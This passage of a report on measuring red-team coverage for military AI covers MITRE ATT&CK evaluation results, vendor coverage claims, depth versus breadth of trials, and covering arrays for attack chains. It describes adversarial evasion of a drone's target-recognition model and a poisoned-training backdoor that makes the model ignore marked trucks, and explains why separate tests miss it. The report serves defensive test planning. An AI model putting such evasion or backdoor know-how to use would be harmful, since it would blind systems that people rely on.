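Both measures rose over time. Average analytic coverage of techniques, for example, went from 70% in the 2020 round to 86% in the 2022 round. But analytic coverage leaves out everything the product failed to record. If a product records 50 of an attack's 100 substeps and flags 45, its analytic coverage is 90%, even though it flagged fewer than half of the substeps.

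Results for a single technique could change completely between rounds. In Archive Collected Data, an attacker compresses or encrypts stolen files before sending them out. Every product with sensors in place recorded this technique in the 2020 round, but only one of 30 did in 2022. The products had generally improved by then, so a decline in quality is unlikely to explain the drop. Shen and colleagues attribute it to differences in the procedures MITRE used, and conclude that a technique is too coarse a unit for measuring coverage. They recommend counting general implementations of each technique, which MITRE took up in its work on implementation coverage in 2026.

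Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) reports more recent data that support the same conclusion. The security vendor Picus Labs ran simulated attacks on companies' working networks, and some of these used Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords. Defences blocked Mimikatz 94% of the time when it read passwords from the memory of the LSASS process, but only 3% when it read them from the Windows registry. ATT&CK places both methods under OS Credential Dumping, so a map without sub-techniques would show them as one cell. Picus sells this kind of testing and chose the simulations, but a gap of 91 points is hard to dismiss.

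The evaluations also show that a product can detect an attack without stopping it. The 2022 round included nine protection tests, in which products were allowed to block the attack. Twenty-two vendors took part, but only 17 of them took the one Linux test. Depending on the test, 53% to 95% of products blocked the attack. In one test, a Word document downloaded and ran hostile code. Three products blocked it late or not at all, although their records showed the connected steps of the attack.

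Shen and colleagues also argue that products defend better when they can connect one step of an attack to the next. Four of the protection tests used separate pieces of a single intrusion from the detection test, and in three of them the share of products that blocked the attack fell to between 55% and 73%. The explanation is plausible, but these results can't confirm it. Those three tests also used stealthier actions, and MITRE never tested whether the products could block the whole intrusion, so there is no baseline for comparison.

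### How vendors arrived at 100%

MITRE publishes counts for each step and gives no scores or rankings. As IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, a German guide for buyers, explains, somebody else has to calculate any percentage, and usually it is the vendor. CrowdStrike's claim about the 2020 round, which imitated the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7, is an example. The company advertised 100% detection coverage across all 20 steps. Shen and colleagues compared this with the 174 substeps that made up the 20 steps:

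| What is counted | Count | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Steps detected, as CrowdStrike claimed | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Substeps recorded | 152 of 174 | 87% |
| Substeps that raised an alarm | 64 of 174 | 37% |

The first row is compatible with the others if a step counts as detected whenever the product detects any part of it. Percentages above 100 were also possible, because one substep in that round could produce several detections. The 29 products averaged about 253 detections each for the 174 substeps, and dividing detections by substeps would give 145%.

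Vendors can also choose which run to report. During an evaluation, they may change a product's settings and try again, and MITRE marks any detection that appears only after a change. Sophos advertises 100% detection in the 2025 round, but a footnote limits the claim to the "Configuration Change" run. Sophos identified the specific technique for 86 of the 90 activities. Palo Alto Networks makes a stronger claim for the two previous rounds, reporting 100% of detections at the technique level, without delays or changes to settings. However, MITRE announces months in advance which group it will imitate, so vendors can prepare.

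A perfect result in the 2022 round also covered only about a quarter of ATT&CK, 46 of the 191 techniques in the catalog at the time. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* warns that a product which detects every technique may also raise alarms on routine actions, such as browsing folders. MITRE later included harmless activity in its tests. William Booth, MITRE's general manager for the evaluations, says in CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* that some products in the 2024 round had higher false-positive rates than detection rates.

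Allie Mellen, an analyst at Forrester, has warned buyers not to trust vendors' claims of 100%. According to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025), she said that these vendors were probably showing selected results, using settings that no customer could live with, or treating the exercise as a contest. But a cyber risk assessment company told Virkud and colleagues that its customers read 90% coverage as "90% secure".

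### The evaluations in 2025 and 2026

*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the number of vendors taking part in MITRE's test fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round, saying it took too many resources. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, said his team makes the test harder each year and sometimes doesn't get the balance right.

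MITRE's 2025 round, with results published that December, was its first to include attacks on cloud infrastructure and to test whether products notice reconnaissance (MITRE, 2025). It also put more emphasis on blocking attacks and on useful alerts. False alarms remained a difficulty. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* notes that three products blocked legitimate activity in one protection test, and that MITRE dropped another test because hostile changes were too hard to distinguish from an administrator's normal work.

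MITRE set up an advisory council for ATT&CK in February 2026. In May, the security company Field Effect (2026) announced that it would join the 2026 round, but no results from that round seem to have appeared by early October. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and others have joined PIVOT, a rival test by the British company SE Labs. Its testers follow each attack from start to finish and report whether a product stopped the attacker, or detected something and let the attacker continue. Poireault expects PIVOT's results in January 2027. A defence buyer who sees a 100% claim now should therefore ask which round it comes from, especially if the vendor has since left the programme.

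### Code coverage and the faults that tests find

Code coverage, a much older measure from software engineering, is the share of a program's code that runs at least once during testing. It resembles exercised coverage in that a line counts once it has run, regardless of what the test could reveal about it. Researchers have been able to check code coverage against results because they can count the faults that tests find.

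In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) built 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs by drawing at random from the developers' own tests. They then deliberately introduced small errors into the code and counted how many each set caught. Coverage correlated with the number of errors caught, but largely because larger sets covered more code and caught more errors. Among sets with the same number of tests, the correlation was low to moderate. More demanding kinds of coverage predicted no better. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but unsuitable as a target.

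Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) disputed part of this in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. They argued that comparing test sets of equal size is unrealistic because testers rarely fix the number of tests first. Testers add tests until they have covered what they want, so size is partly a result of the coverage they aim for. Holmes is also an author of this paper, which suggests that the 2014 result should not be treated as settling how to control for size.

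Kochhar, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Code Coverage and Postrelease Defects*, used real faults. They compared the test coverage of 100 large open-source Java projects with the bugs that users and developers reported after release, and found no significant correlation for whole projects and none for individual files. This is the closest parallel to asking whether red-team coverage predicts later compromise. However, the study is observational, and projects with many users may both test more and receive more bug reports.

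*On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) compared ten fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. In 23-hour runs on 24 programs, the amount of code a fuzzer covered correlated very strongly with the number of bugs it found. But ranking the fuzzers by coverage and ranking them by bugs found gave results that did not agree strongly, so the fuzzer that covered the most code was not necessarily the one that found the most bugs.

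### Neuron coverage

Researchers have adapted code coverage to AI models. Neuron coverage is the share of a neural network's internal units that at least one test input activates. If this measure worked as hoped, testers could expect to find more of the model's errors by raising it.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues changed existing evasion attacks so that they were designed to also activate a wider variety of units. Higher neuron coverage made the resulting inputs expose fewer errors and look less natural, and it concentrated the model's wrong answers in fewer categories.

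Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) reached a compatible result in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, which repeated and extended an earlier study by another group. They compared methods that try to raise coverage with methods that use the model's gradients, which show how to change an input to increase the model's error. The gradient methods exposed more errors, but retraining on the inputs they generated did not repair the errors that the coverage methods had found, so the coverage methods still revealed something different.

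### How far the findings apply to red teams

Neuron coverage measures activity inside a model, while ATLAS coverage measures how much of a list of attacks has been tried, so a failure of the first doesn't prove that the second fails. The neuron studies are better read as a warning against turning a measure into a target, because testers who pursued a plausible measure got worse tests. A red team under pressure to reach 80% coverage might likewise choose quick techniques over the attack most likely to blind the drone.

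Code coverage also differs from technique coverage because a tool records which lines ran, out of a known total, whereas people choose the technique labels and the catalog of attacks is incomplete. Attackers also look for places that testers neglected, while program faults stay where they are. These differences suggest that technique coverage should predict less than code coverage does. However, trying one more technique may be worth more than running one more line, because most lines contain no fault, while somebody has used or demonstrated every attack in ATLAS.

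The problem of size almost certainly applies to red teams. A team with six months will try more techniques than a team with six weeks and will probably find more weaknesses, whether or not variety itself helps. A programme office that compares two campaigns should check the hours and number of trials in each before it treats higher coverage as a sign of better testing. As with the fuzzers, a team may find more weaknesses as its coverage rises even though coverage is a poor way to choose between teams.

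### A study of exercised coverage

Researchers could adapt Kochhar and colleagues' design to red teams by collecting records from many campaigns, calculating coverage with one technique list and one counting rule, and tracking which systems were later compromised. For military AI, this would be slow and probably misleading, because compromises are rare, governments keep them secret, and a system that nobody has attacked would look the same as one that had resisted attack.

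An experiment could use independent attackers in place of the enemy. Researchers would make three copies of each of 12 vehicle-recognition systems. They would tell one red team to try as many of the applicable techniques as it can on the first copy, and a team of similar skill to make the second copy miss vehicles by any means it likes. Both teams would have the same access and 200 hours. Engineers would repair what each team finds. No red team would test the third copy. The independent attackers, who wouldn't know which copy is which, would then have two weeks to make each copy miss vehicles, and the researchers would record whether they succeed and how long it takes.

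Comparing the first two copies would show whether pursuing coverage protects a system better than pursuing the mission effect, and comparing them with the third would show whether either campaign was worth its cost. To test the coverage percentage, the researchers would also need to vary how many techniques the first team tries while keeping its hours and number of trials the same. If systems with higher coverage then resisted attack for longer, programme offices would have some reason to treat the figure as a sign of security. A study of twelve systems could detect only a large effect, so several programmes would probably have to pool their results.

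## Breadth gained at the expense of depth

Repeat trials of a technique don't increase exercised coverage, so a team with a fixed number of trials can raise its figure by trying more techniques fewer times each. It then loses the later trials of each technique, which may reveal more about the defence than the first.

### Why one test does not settle a cell

SpecterOps' *Why a Single Test Case is Insufficient* (2024), by Jared Atkinson, works through an example from network defence. An intruder who wants to find where a valuable account is logged in can list the connections between machines on the network. Two public tools do this, one a PowerShell script and the other a Beacon Object File, which is a small C program that runs inside an attack tool already on the machine. Both call the same Windows function but run by different mechanisms, which Atkinson calls execution modalities.

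He then compares two real detection rules:

| Rule | PowerShell script | Beacon Object File |
|---|---|---|
| Fires when the name "Get-NetSession" appears in PowerShell's logs | Detected | Missed |
| Fires when any program calls the underlying Windows procedure | Detected | Detected |

Suppose a red team runs the PowerShell script and the defenders report catching it. Either rule could have raised the alert, and the team often can't look inside a commercial product to see which one did. If it was the first rule, an intruder can avoid detection by switching tools. Atkinson therefore calls the first test "as good as meaningless" for showing that the defence will catch other versions.

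Atkinson recommends choosing a second test that differs from the first in one important respect. If the defenders miss the Beacon Object File, their rule probably depends on PowerShell. If they catch both tools with separate rules, he advises assuming that each rule detects only its own tool until more tests show otherwise. For this reason, he considers ordinary red-team exercises a poor way to measure detection coverage and prefers purple-team exercises, in which attackers and defenders work through several versions of each behaviour together.

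The same reasoning applies to the drone system when an attack fails. Suppose the team paints a truck with a hostile pattern from a published paper, and the model still labels it a vehicle. The model may be hard to fool, or the contractor may have trained it on that very pattern. Repeating the test with the same pattern can't show which explanation is right, but testing a newly designed pattern of the same size, in the same place on the truck, might.

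A successful attack is more informative than a single failed attempt, which can't rule out a weakness. If the truck disappears from the model's output even once under realistic conditions, the programme office knows that the attack can work, although it doesn't yet know how often.

The Picus Labs simulations show that a favourable result can be narrow. Defences blocked the password-stealing tool Mimikatz 94% of the time, but Help Net Security notes that the test used one known build, and that recompiling the tool would change the fingerprint that defences recognise. When Mimikatz read passwords from memory outside the LSASS process, defences blocked it only 17% of the time.

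Test results can also become outdated. NetSPI, a company that sells security testing, relays anecdotes in which a well-known security product blocked a researcher's action but allowed the same action a week later. The company recommends estimating coverage of a technique only after trying many procedures.

### Counting implementations

In September 2026, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does research with security companies and their customers, published a way to measure depth within a cell. Feffer explains that the method starts by listing a technique's implementations. One technique is to create a Windows scheduled task, which runs a program at a set time. An intruder can do this with PowerShell, with the command-line program schtasks.exe, with an XML task definition, or by changing the Windows registry directly. Each leaves different evidence for defenders to find.

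Implementation coverage is the number of listed implementations that a defender's rules can detect, divided by the total number listed. If the rules detect two of eight, coverage is 2/8. A heatmap that turns a cell green for any working detection would show the same green for 2/8 as for 8/8.

The Center built its catalog of implementations by combining examples from ATT&CK with Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small attack tests, and using a language model to break them into a standard form. The denominator still involves judgement. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Suspicious Scheduled Task Creation and Execution on Windows* (2025) names four routes to a scheduled task: Task Scheduler, PowerShell, direct calls to Windows functions, and the management system WMI. These only partly match the routes in Feffer's example. A team that reports 2/8 should therefore attach its list of eight along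 with its list of techniques.

The Center's second measure, detection quality, has two parts. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid or manipulate the signal that a rule depends on. Precision is how well the signal separates hostile activity from ordinary activity. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025), the previous edition of this work, ranks robustness on five levels:

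| Level | What the signal depends on |
|---|---|
| 1 | Short-lived values |
| 2 | A tool the attacker brings |
| 3 | A tool already on the machine |
| 4 | Behaviour common to some implementations |
| 5 | Behaviour common to the whole technique or sub-technique |

Scheduled tasks show why both scores are needed. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Scheduled Task/Job* gives level 5 to a rule that watches for the files Windows writes when it schedules a task, because every implementation produces them. But the Center's *How to Build a Robust Detection* warns that watching these files produces many false alarms. It also considers a rule based on event 4698, the Windows log entry for task creation, which catches most implementations but misses tasks that an intruder creates through the registry. Administrators who schedule tasks can also trigger this rule. The defender's choice is therefore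 between a robust rule that overwhelms analysts and a more manageable one with a known gap.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has released a calculator that reads detection rules and estimates their implementation coverage, robustness and precision. In a case study, the Center's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* examined 144 rules from the public Sigma collection that use Windows security logs, and concluded that the rules' ATT&CK labels alone don't show how deep or how good the detection is. This supports Virkud and colleagues' doubts about counting labels.

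The calculator bases its score on what the rules contain, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a rule works on a live network. *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) reports research in which 47% of 14,652 detections needed fixing. A defender still has to run attacks to find out which rules fire.

Red teams can adopt implementation coverage by counting the implementations they tried instead of those that a rule detects. The Center built its catalog from ATT&CK material, so a team working from ATLAS would have to write its own lists. Robustness is also useful for judging AI defences. A filter that recognises one published pattern resembles a level 1 or 2 detection, because an attacker can print another pattern. Precision matters to the soldiers who use the system, since a filter that rejects every unusual paint scheme would also reject harmless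 trucks.

### What varies within an evasion attack

A red team can fill the cell *Evade AI Model* with one painted truck and one flight, but the attacks in that cell differ more from one another than the ways of scheduling a task do. An attacker who has broken into the video link can change individual pixels in the images. An attacker on the ground can change only what the camera sees, and the change has to work despite distance, shadow and the camera's processing.

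Two academic experiments show how much the conditions matter. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues photographed altered images from various distances and angles, and the model they tested classified most of the photographs correctly. A year later, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues designed their attack to work across many viewpoints. They 3D-printed a toy turtle that a model labelled a rifle from most angles. A red team that tried only the first kind of attack could record physical evasion as covered and wrongly conclude that it was impractical.

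For the target-recognition system, a tester would need to vary at least the following:

| Factor | Settings to try |
|---|---|
| Form of the attack | Altered video, painted pattern, sticker, netting, decoy, laser aimed at the camera |
| Attacker's knowledge | None, results from queries, access to a similar model, access to the model itself |
| Intended error | Vehicle missed, vehicle given the wrong label, vehicle reported where there is none |
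| Sensor | Daylight camera, thermal camera |
| View | Height, angle, distance, speed, part of the vehicle hidden |
| Surroundings | Time of day, weather, season, background |
| Vehicle | Type, colour, load |
| Processing | Video compression, model version, confidence needed before the system reports a vehicle |

The number of combinations grows quickly as test variables are added. Three physical attacks, three levels of attacker knowledge, two sensors, three heights and two lighting conditions make 108 combinations. A team can try at most 14% of these with 15 trials, or 56% with 60.

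The team can learn something useful without testing all 108 combinations. Fifteen carefully chosen trials are enough to include every pair of settings at least once, such as netting with the thermal camera or a painted pattern at the greatest height. This is a sensible way to look for surprises, but it tests each full combination at most once and could easily miss an attack that works only when three particular settings coincide.

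### How to divide 300 trials

Suppose the red team can run 300 trials, the list has 28 applicable techniques, and every attack fails. Running 15 trials on each of 20 techniques gives an exercised coverage of 71%, while running 60 on each of five gives 18%. The two campaigns also support different claims about how often each attack might succeed.

Let p be the probability that an attack succeeds in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that n of them all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is exactly 5%:

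(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 18% with 15 trials and 4.9% with 60. An attack with a true success rate of 18% would still fail in all 15 trials in about one campaign out of 20. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the bound, in this case 20% and 5%.

| | 20 techniques | 5 techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per technique | 15 | 60 |
| Exercised coverage | 71% | 18% |
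| Upper bound for each tested technique | 18% | 4.9% |
| Upper bound if all the bounds must hold together | 33% | 7.4% |
| Applicable techniques with no trials | 8 | 23 |

The fourth row adjusts for the number of bounds reported. When a report gives 20 separate bounds, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be much higher than 5%. To keep the overall chance at 5% or less, the team can divide 0.05 by the number of techniques before using the formula. This makes the broad campaign's bounds considerably weaker.

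A report could also pool the results and claim that the system resisted all 300 attacks, which gives an upper bound of 1% on the average success rate across the team's own mixture of attacks. An enemy has no reason to use that mixture. If one of the 20 techniques works 18% of the time and the other 19 never work, the average is still below 1%, but the enemy will use the one that works.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Fifteen passes over one truck on one afternoon share the same light, aircraft and paint, so if the painter mixed the colours wrongly, all 15 could fail for the same reason. The 15 passes may therefore provide little more evidence than a single trial. Using separate days, vehicles and copies of the pattern would bring the trials closer to independence.

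The bound also applies only to a fixed attack method, not to an enemy who studies the failures and changes the attack. If the team deliberately varies the conditions, the bound applies to the average success rate over the tested conditions. Any single condition tested only once has a bound of 95%.

The choice between 15 and 60 trials is hardest for physical attacks. A team can run thousands of digital attacks on recorded video overnight, so it may get both breadth and depth with those. But each test flight needs an aircraft, a crew, a prepared vehicle and suitable weather. A programme office that sees a large total should ask how many trials involved a real camera in the air.

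### What the score rewards

In the example, each new technique tested adds 1/28, or 3.6 percentage points, to the coverage figure, while a sixteenth trial of the same technique adds nothing. A team could reach 100% with 28 trials, one for each technique, and the other 272 could not improve its score. With only one trial each, every technique would have an upper bound of 95%.

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. It comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. Before anyone rewards coverage, a high figure may be a fair sign of effort, because teams that spend more time testing usually try more techniques. Once coverage affects payment or reputation, a team can raise the figure without doing the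 extra work, and the figure becomes a poorer sign of effort.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a related problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), in which a worker divides effort between several tasks and the employer can measure some better than others. If putting effort into one task makes it harder to put effort into another, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. One of their examples is paying teachers for pupils' test scores, which may lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. When the unmeasured task is important enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage.

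A red team has to divide its hours between trying new techniques, which coverage measures, and investigating each technique thoroughly, which it does not. If the model applies, a programme office should therefore either measure depth as well or keep coverage out of the payment terms. The fixed wage works in the model only if people will do some of the work without a bonus. This seems a reasonable assumption for many testers, who enjoy breaking things and want to keep their reputations, but a contractor under pressure to finish may be less conscientious.

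The market for detection tools already rewards breadth. Help Net Security's *UltraViolet Cyber Equinox measures detection coverage against MITRE frameworks* (2026) reports a customer trial in which one review found a way to raise coverage from 59 of 222 techniques (26.6%) to 136 (61.3%). UltraViolet Cyber maps coverage against ATLAS as well as ATT&CK. It says its engineers test each recommended detection before deployment, so the additions may all be useful. But adding a second detection to close a serious gap in detecting one of the original 59 techniques would not have raised the percentage.

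The University of Szeged's *Test Coverage Analysis*, a description of a student project topic, warns about the same incentive in software testing. It says that test leaders should not reward artificial increases in code coverage or demand 100% without considering the context, and that engineers should not add meaningless tests to raise the number.

The contractor that builds the drone system also has an incentive to do well on the test. If it knows the government's red team will work through a published list using well-known tools, it can train the model on the patterns those tools produce. The red team's attacks then fail and the report looks excellent, although a new pattern might still work. Vendors in MITRE's evaluations could prepare in a similar way.

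Some of this preparation is worthwhile, because an enemy can download the same tools and a contractor that closes a known weakness improves the system. The harm comes when a reader treats success against familiar attacks as evidence about unfamiliar ones. A programme office can limit this by publishing the list of techniques but keeping some implementations secret until the test.

It is plausible that red teams rewarded for coverage will sacrifice depth, but these arguments are not evidence of how often this happens in defence programmes. An official who suspects a team of doing this can check its trial log. If most techniques have only one or two trials, and the hardest have no more than the easiest, the team was probably trying to raise its coverage percentage.

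### When breadth is the better choice

A team can also waste its trials by testing the wrong techniques in depth. If it spends all 300 on painted patterns, it may establish that they rarely work but never discover that a cheap laser blinds the camera every time. The five-technique campaign provides no evidence about 23 applicable techniques, and a small upper bound on the success rates of the other five doesn't compensate for that.

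Help Net Security's *How AI is reshaping attack path analysis* (2026), an article that recommends a commercial reporting product, argues for using the heatmap to plan tests. An empty area prompts a team to ask whether the organisation is protected there or nobody has tested it. The article also notes that attackers look for the easiest route instead of spreading their effort evenly, so thinly tested areas may be good places to test next. These are good reasons to draw the map before and during a campaign, but not to treat the finished map as a score.

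A simple calculation shows when a broad campaign finds more than a deep one. Suppose exactly one of the 28 techniques works against the drone system. The first two columns of results below assume that the team has no idea which one it is. The last two assume that intelligence has correctly narrowed it down to five, and that both campaigns include those five.

| How often the attack works | No idea: 20 techniques | No idea: 5 techniques | Narrowed to five: 20 techniques | Narrowed to five: 5 techniques |
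|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of trials | 71% | 18% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 5% of trials | 38% | 17% | 54% | 95% |
| 1% of trials | 10% | 8% | 14% | 45% |

Each percentage is the chance that the team sees at least one success. If the team has no idea where the weakness lies, the broad campaign is better in every row. In the first row, the broad campaign's chance of finding the weakness equals its exercised coverage, because 15 trials will almost certainly reveal an attack that works half the time. Depth is valuable when the team has good reason to look in a particular place. If an attack works in 5% of trials, the deep campaign finds it more often when the team is at least about 46% sure that the attack is among the five.

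A team can often begin by sweeping all 28 techniques with three trials each. This would use 84 trials and have an 88% chance of revealing any given attack that works half the time. The team could then spend the remaining 216 trials on the four techniques that look most dangerous, with 54 each. If all 54 trials of a technique fail, the upper bound on its success rate is 5.4%. The sweep would miss most weaknesses that appear occasionally, since three trials have a 14% chance of revealing an attack that works 5% of the time. The team should therefore choose the four partly by how much harm a success would do, and by near misses such as a sharp fall in the model's confidence.

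Breadth makes most sense early in development, when nobody knows where the system is weak and engineers can still change the design. It also suits attacks that take little effort to try and tend to work either nearly always or not at all. After a major change, such as a new camera, another broad round of tests can reveal weaknesses that the earlier tests could not have found.

Depth is better when the programme office has a credible assessment of what the enemy will do, when an attack works only some of the time, or when the contractor claims to have repaired a known weakness. MITRE also advises a narrow start for defenders trying its methods for ambiguous techniques, which can look the same whether an intruder or an administrator uses them. Cunningham (2026) suggests starting with one or two that matter most to the organisation and recording how false alarms, missed detections and analysts'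 workload change.

A performance requirement can determine how many trials each technique needs. Suppose the programme office will accept the system only if the red team can show, with 95% confidence, that a given attack hides a vehicle less than 10% of the time. If the attack fails in all of 15 trials, the upper bound on its success rate is still 18%. The team needs 29 trials per technique, all without a success, to meet the requirement. With 300 trials in total, it can test ten techniques to this standard, which gives an exercised coverage of 36%.

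## Attack chains that separate tests leave out

The 29-trial requirement applies to one technique at a time. An enemy who wants the drone system to miss a vehicle may need several techniques in a row, and a red team can test each of them thoroughly without running them in sequence. Military testers call such a sequence a kill chain, a term that also appears in American defence test rules.

### What one step gives the next

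An earlier step can give the attacker access, as when a stolen password opens the store of training images. It can also give the attacker knowledge. An attacker with a copy of the model can try thousands of patterns on a private computer and take only the best one into the field. An earlier step can also give the attacker trust, because a file from an approved supplier's account may skip checks that the same file would face from a stranger.

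How hard a technique is depends on which steps the attacker has already completed. If a team that has never seen the model fails to fool it by painting patterns on trucks, that is weak evidence that an enemy with a stolen copy would fail too.

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, builds the tests in its *CyScenarioBench* from attack trees, which are diagrams that record the preconditions, dependencies and constraints of each step. A red team could make a simpler version by noting what an attacker must already have to use each technique on its list, then checking which other techniques on the list would provide it.

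### A hidden trigger that two tests miss

A hostile state could get altered images into a contractor's training set so that the model learns to ignore any vehicle with a certain marking. The model would work normally on everything else, so it would pass its acceptance tests and go into service. A year later, the state could put the marking on its trucks, and the model would ignore them.

To test for poisoning, the contractor's testers add altered images to a copy of the training set, retrain the model and measure its accuracy on the usual test images. None of the test images includes the marking used in the altered ones, so accuracy hardly changes and the testers record that the attack failed. The government's red team runs an evasion test with painted trucks and an untampered model. Even if the team happens to paint the right marking, this model has never learned to ignore trucks that carry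 it, so that attack fails too.

| Model | Truck | Result | Who tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | Ordinary | Vehicle found | Both teams, as a baseline |
| Untampered | With the marking | Vehicle found | Government team |
| Tampered | Ordinary | Vehicle found | Contractor's team |
| Tampered | With the marking | Vehicle missed | Nobody |

Each team has reported its result accurately, and the programme office can count two techniques as covered. But the weakness appears only when someone shows the marked truck to the tampered model.

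A more careful poisoning test would include the marking in its test images and reveal the problem in the laboratory. It still wouldn't show whether the camera can pick out the marking from the air, or whether the contractor's checks would have removed the altered images before training. To answer the first question, the contractor could give the tampered model to the government team for a test flight. The programme office would probably have to arrange this, since the contractor holds the data and the government team has the aircraft.

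The government team also can't rule out a hidden trigger by attacking the model that troops will use, because it would have to guess the marking from a practically unlimited number of possibilities.

### How many chains a full heatmap can leave out

Suppose there are 12 attack techniques, three for each of four stages. In stage A the attacker gets into the contractor's network, in stage B they learn about the model, in stage C they tamper with data or software, and in stage D they exploit the result in the field. If any technique can follow any technique from the stage before, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 chains.

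The chains A1-B1-C1-D1, A2-B2-C2-D2 and A3-B3-C3-D3 together use all 12 techniques. A team that runs these three has 100% exercised coverage but has run only 3.7% of the possible chains. Twelve separate tests would also give 100% coverage without running any chain.

A team that can't run all 81 chains can aim to include every pair of techniques from different stages. There are six ways to choose two stages and nine pairs for each choice, which makes 54 pairs. One chain contains six pairs, so the team needs at least nine chains. These nine are sufficient:

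| Chain | Stage A | Stage B | Stage C | Stage D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 |
| 2 | A1 | B2 | C2 | D2 |
| 3 | A1 | B3 | C3 | D3 |
| 4 | A2 | B1 | C2 | D3 |
| 5 | A2 | B2 | C3 | D1 |
| 6 | A2 | B3 | C1 | D2 |
| 7 | A3 | B1 | C3 | D2 |
| 8 | A3 | B2 | C1 | D3 |
| 9 | A3 | B3 | C2 | D1 |

Every pair appears exactly once. For example, B2 and D3 occur together in chain 8.

### Covering arrays

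The table of nine chains is a covering array, which software testers use to find faults that depend on a combination of settings. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give an example with two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols. These make eight combinations, but four tests can cover every pair of settings.

*Combinatorial Testing*, a reference chapter, writes a covering array as CA(N; t, k, v). It has N rows and k columns, and each column can take v values. In an array of strength t, every possible combination of values in any t columns appears in at least one row. The nine chains form a CA(9; 2, 4, 3). As the problem grows, the fraction of full combinations that need testing shrinks quickly. According to the same chapter, 20 settings with five values each have about 95 trillion full combinations, but as few as 45 tests can include every pair of values.

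Covering arrays are useful because software failures seldom depend on many settings at once. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, summarises studies from 1999 to 2004 which found that one or two settings caused most failures and that progressively fewer failures involved three or more. In one of its examples, a fault appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. The hidden trigger is similar because the error occurs only when the model has been tampered with and the truck is marked.

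LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a reprint of the 2009 article, reports that a single value caused roughly 40% of the failures in a web server, two values together caused another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. Testing every pair of values would therefore have left out the conditions for roughly 30% of the failures. NIST recommends testing combinations of four to six settings for strong assurance, but doesn't promise that this will find every defect.

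The table of nine chains has the same gap. If the drone system fails only when an attacker combines A1, B1 and C2, the team will miss the weakness. Chain 1 includes A1 and B1, chain 2 includes A1 and C2, and chain 4 includes B1 and C2, but no chain includes all three.

| Tests run | Techniques | Pairs | Triples | Whole chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 separate tests | 12 of 12 | 0 of 54 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 81 |
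| 3 chains | 12 of 12 | 18 of 54 (33%) | 12 of 108 (11%) | 3 of 81 (3.7%) |
| 9 chains | 12 of 12 | 54 of 54 | 36 of 108 (33%) | 9 of 81 (11%) |
| 27 chains | 12 of 12 | 54 of 54 | 108 of 108 | 27 of 81 (33%) |

The rows for 9 and 27 chains assume that the team chooses them as well as possible. NIST calls this kind of measure combinatorial coverage, the degree to which a set of tests includes the possible combinations. A red team could report the pair figure next to its exercised coverage with almost no extra work, since both come from the same log. NIST's free tool, ACTS, generates arrays for combinations of two to six settings.

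The method is less reliable for attack chains than for software settings. A tester can choose the operating system and processor, but a chain stops when a step fails. If A1 fails in chain 1, the team never tries C1 with D1, although the plan lists that pair as covered. The team can give itself the access that A1 should have provided and continue, as long as it records this as a white card. It should count a pair as covered only if both techniques ran and the second could use what the first produced.

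Some chains also make no sense. For instance, knowing how the model was trained doesn't help an attacker who only jams the video link. The team has to replace such chains with workable ones, and may then need more than nine chains to include every remaining pair.

NIST's evidence also concerns accidental faults, whereas an enemy chooses its attack chain and may prefer a long, unusual one because nobody has tested it. So the share of attacks that need three or four specific techniques could well be higher than the share of software failures that need three or four specific settings.

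Running more chains leaves fewer trials for each. With 300 trials, a team can run each of nine chains 33 times, and if every attack fails, the 95% upper bound on each chain's success rate is 8.7%. If the team tests all 81 chains, it can run each only three times, and the bound rises to 63%. Covering all pairs is a reasonable compromise when the team doesn't know which chain the enemy would choose.

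### How separate results mislead in both directions

A programme office with a success rate for each technique may be tempted to multiply them to estimate the chance that a whole chain works. This is correct only if each rate was measured with the earlier steps already complete. For a chain of four steps, the general formula is:

P(chain) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

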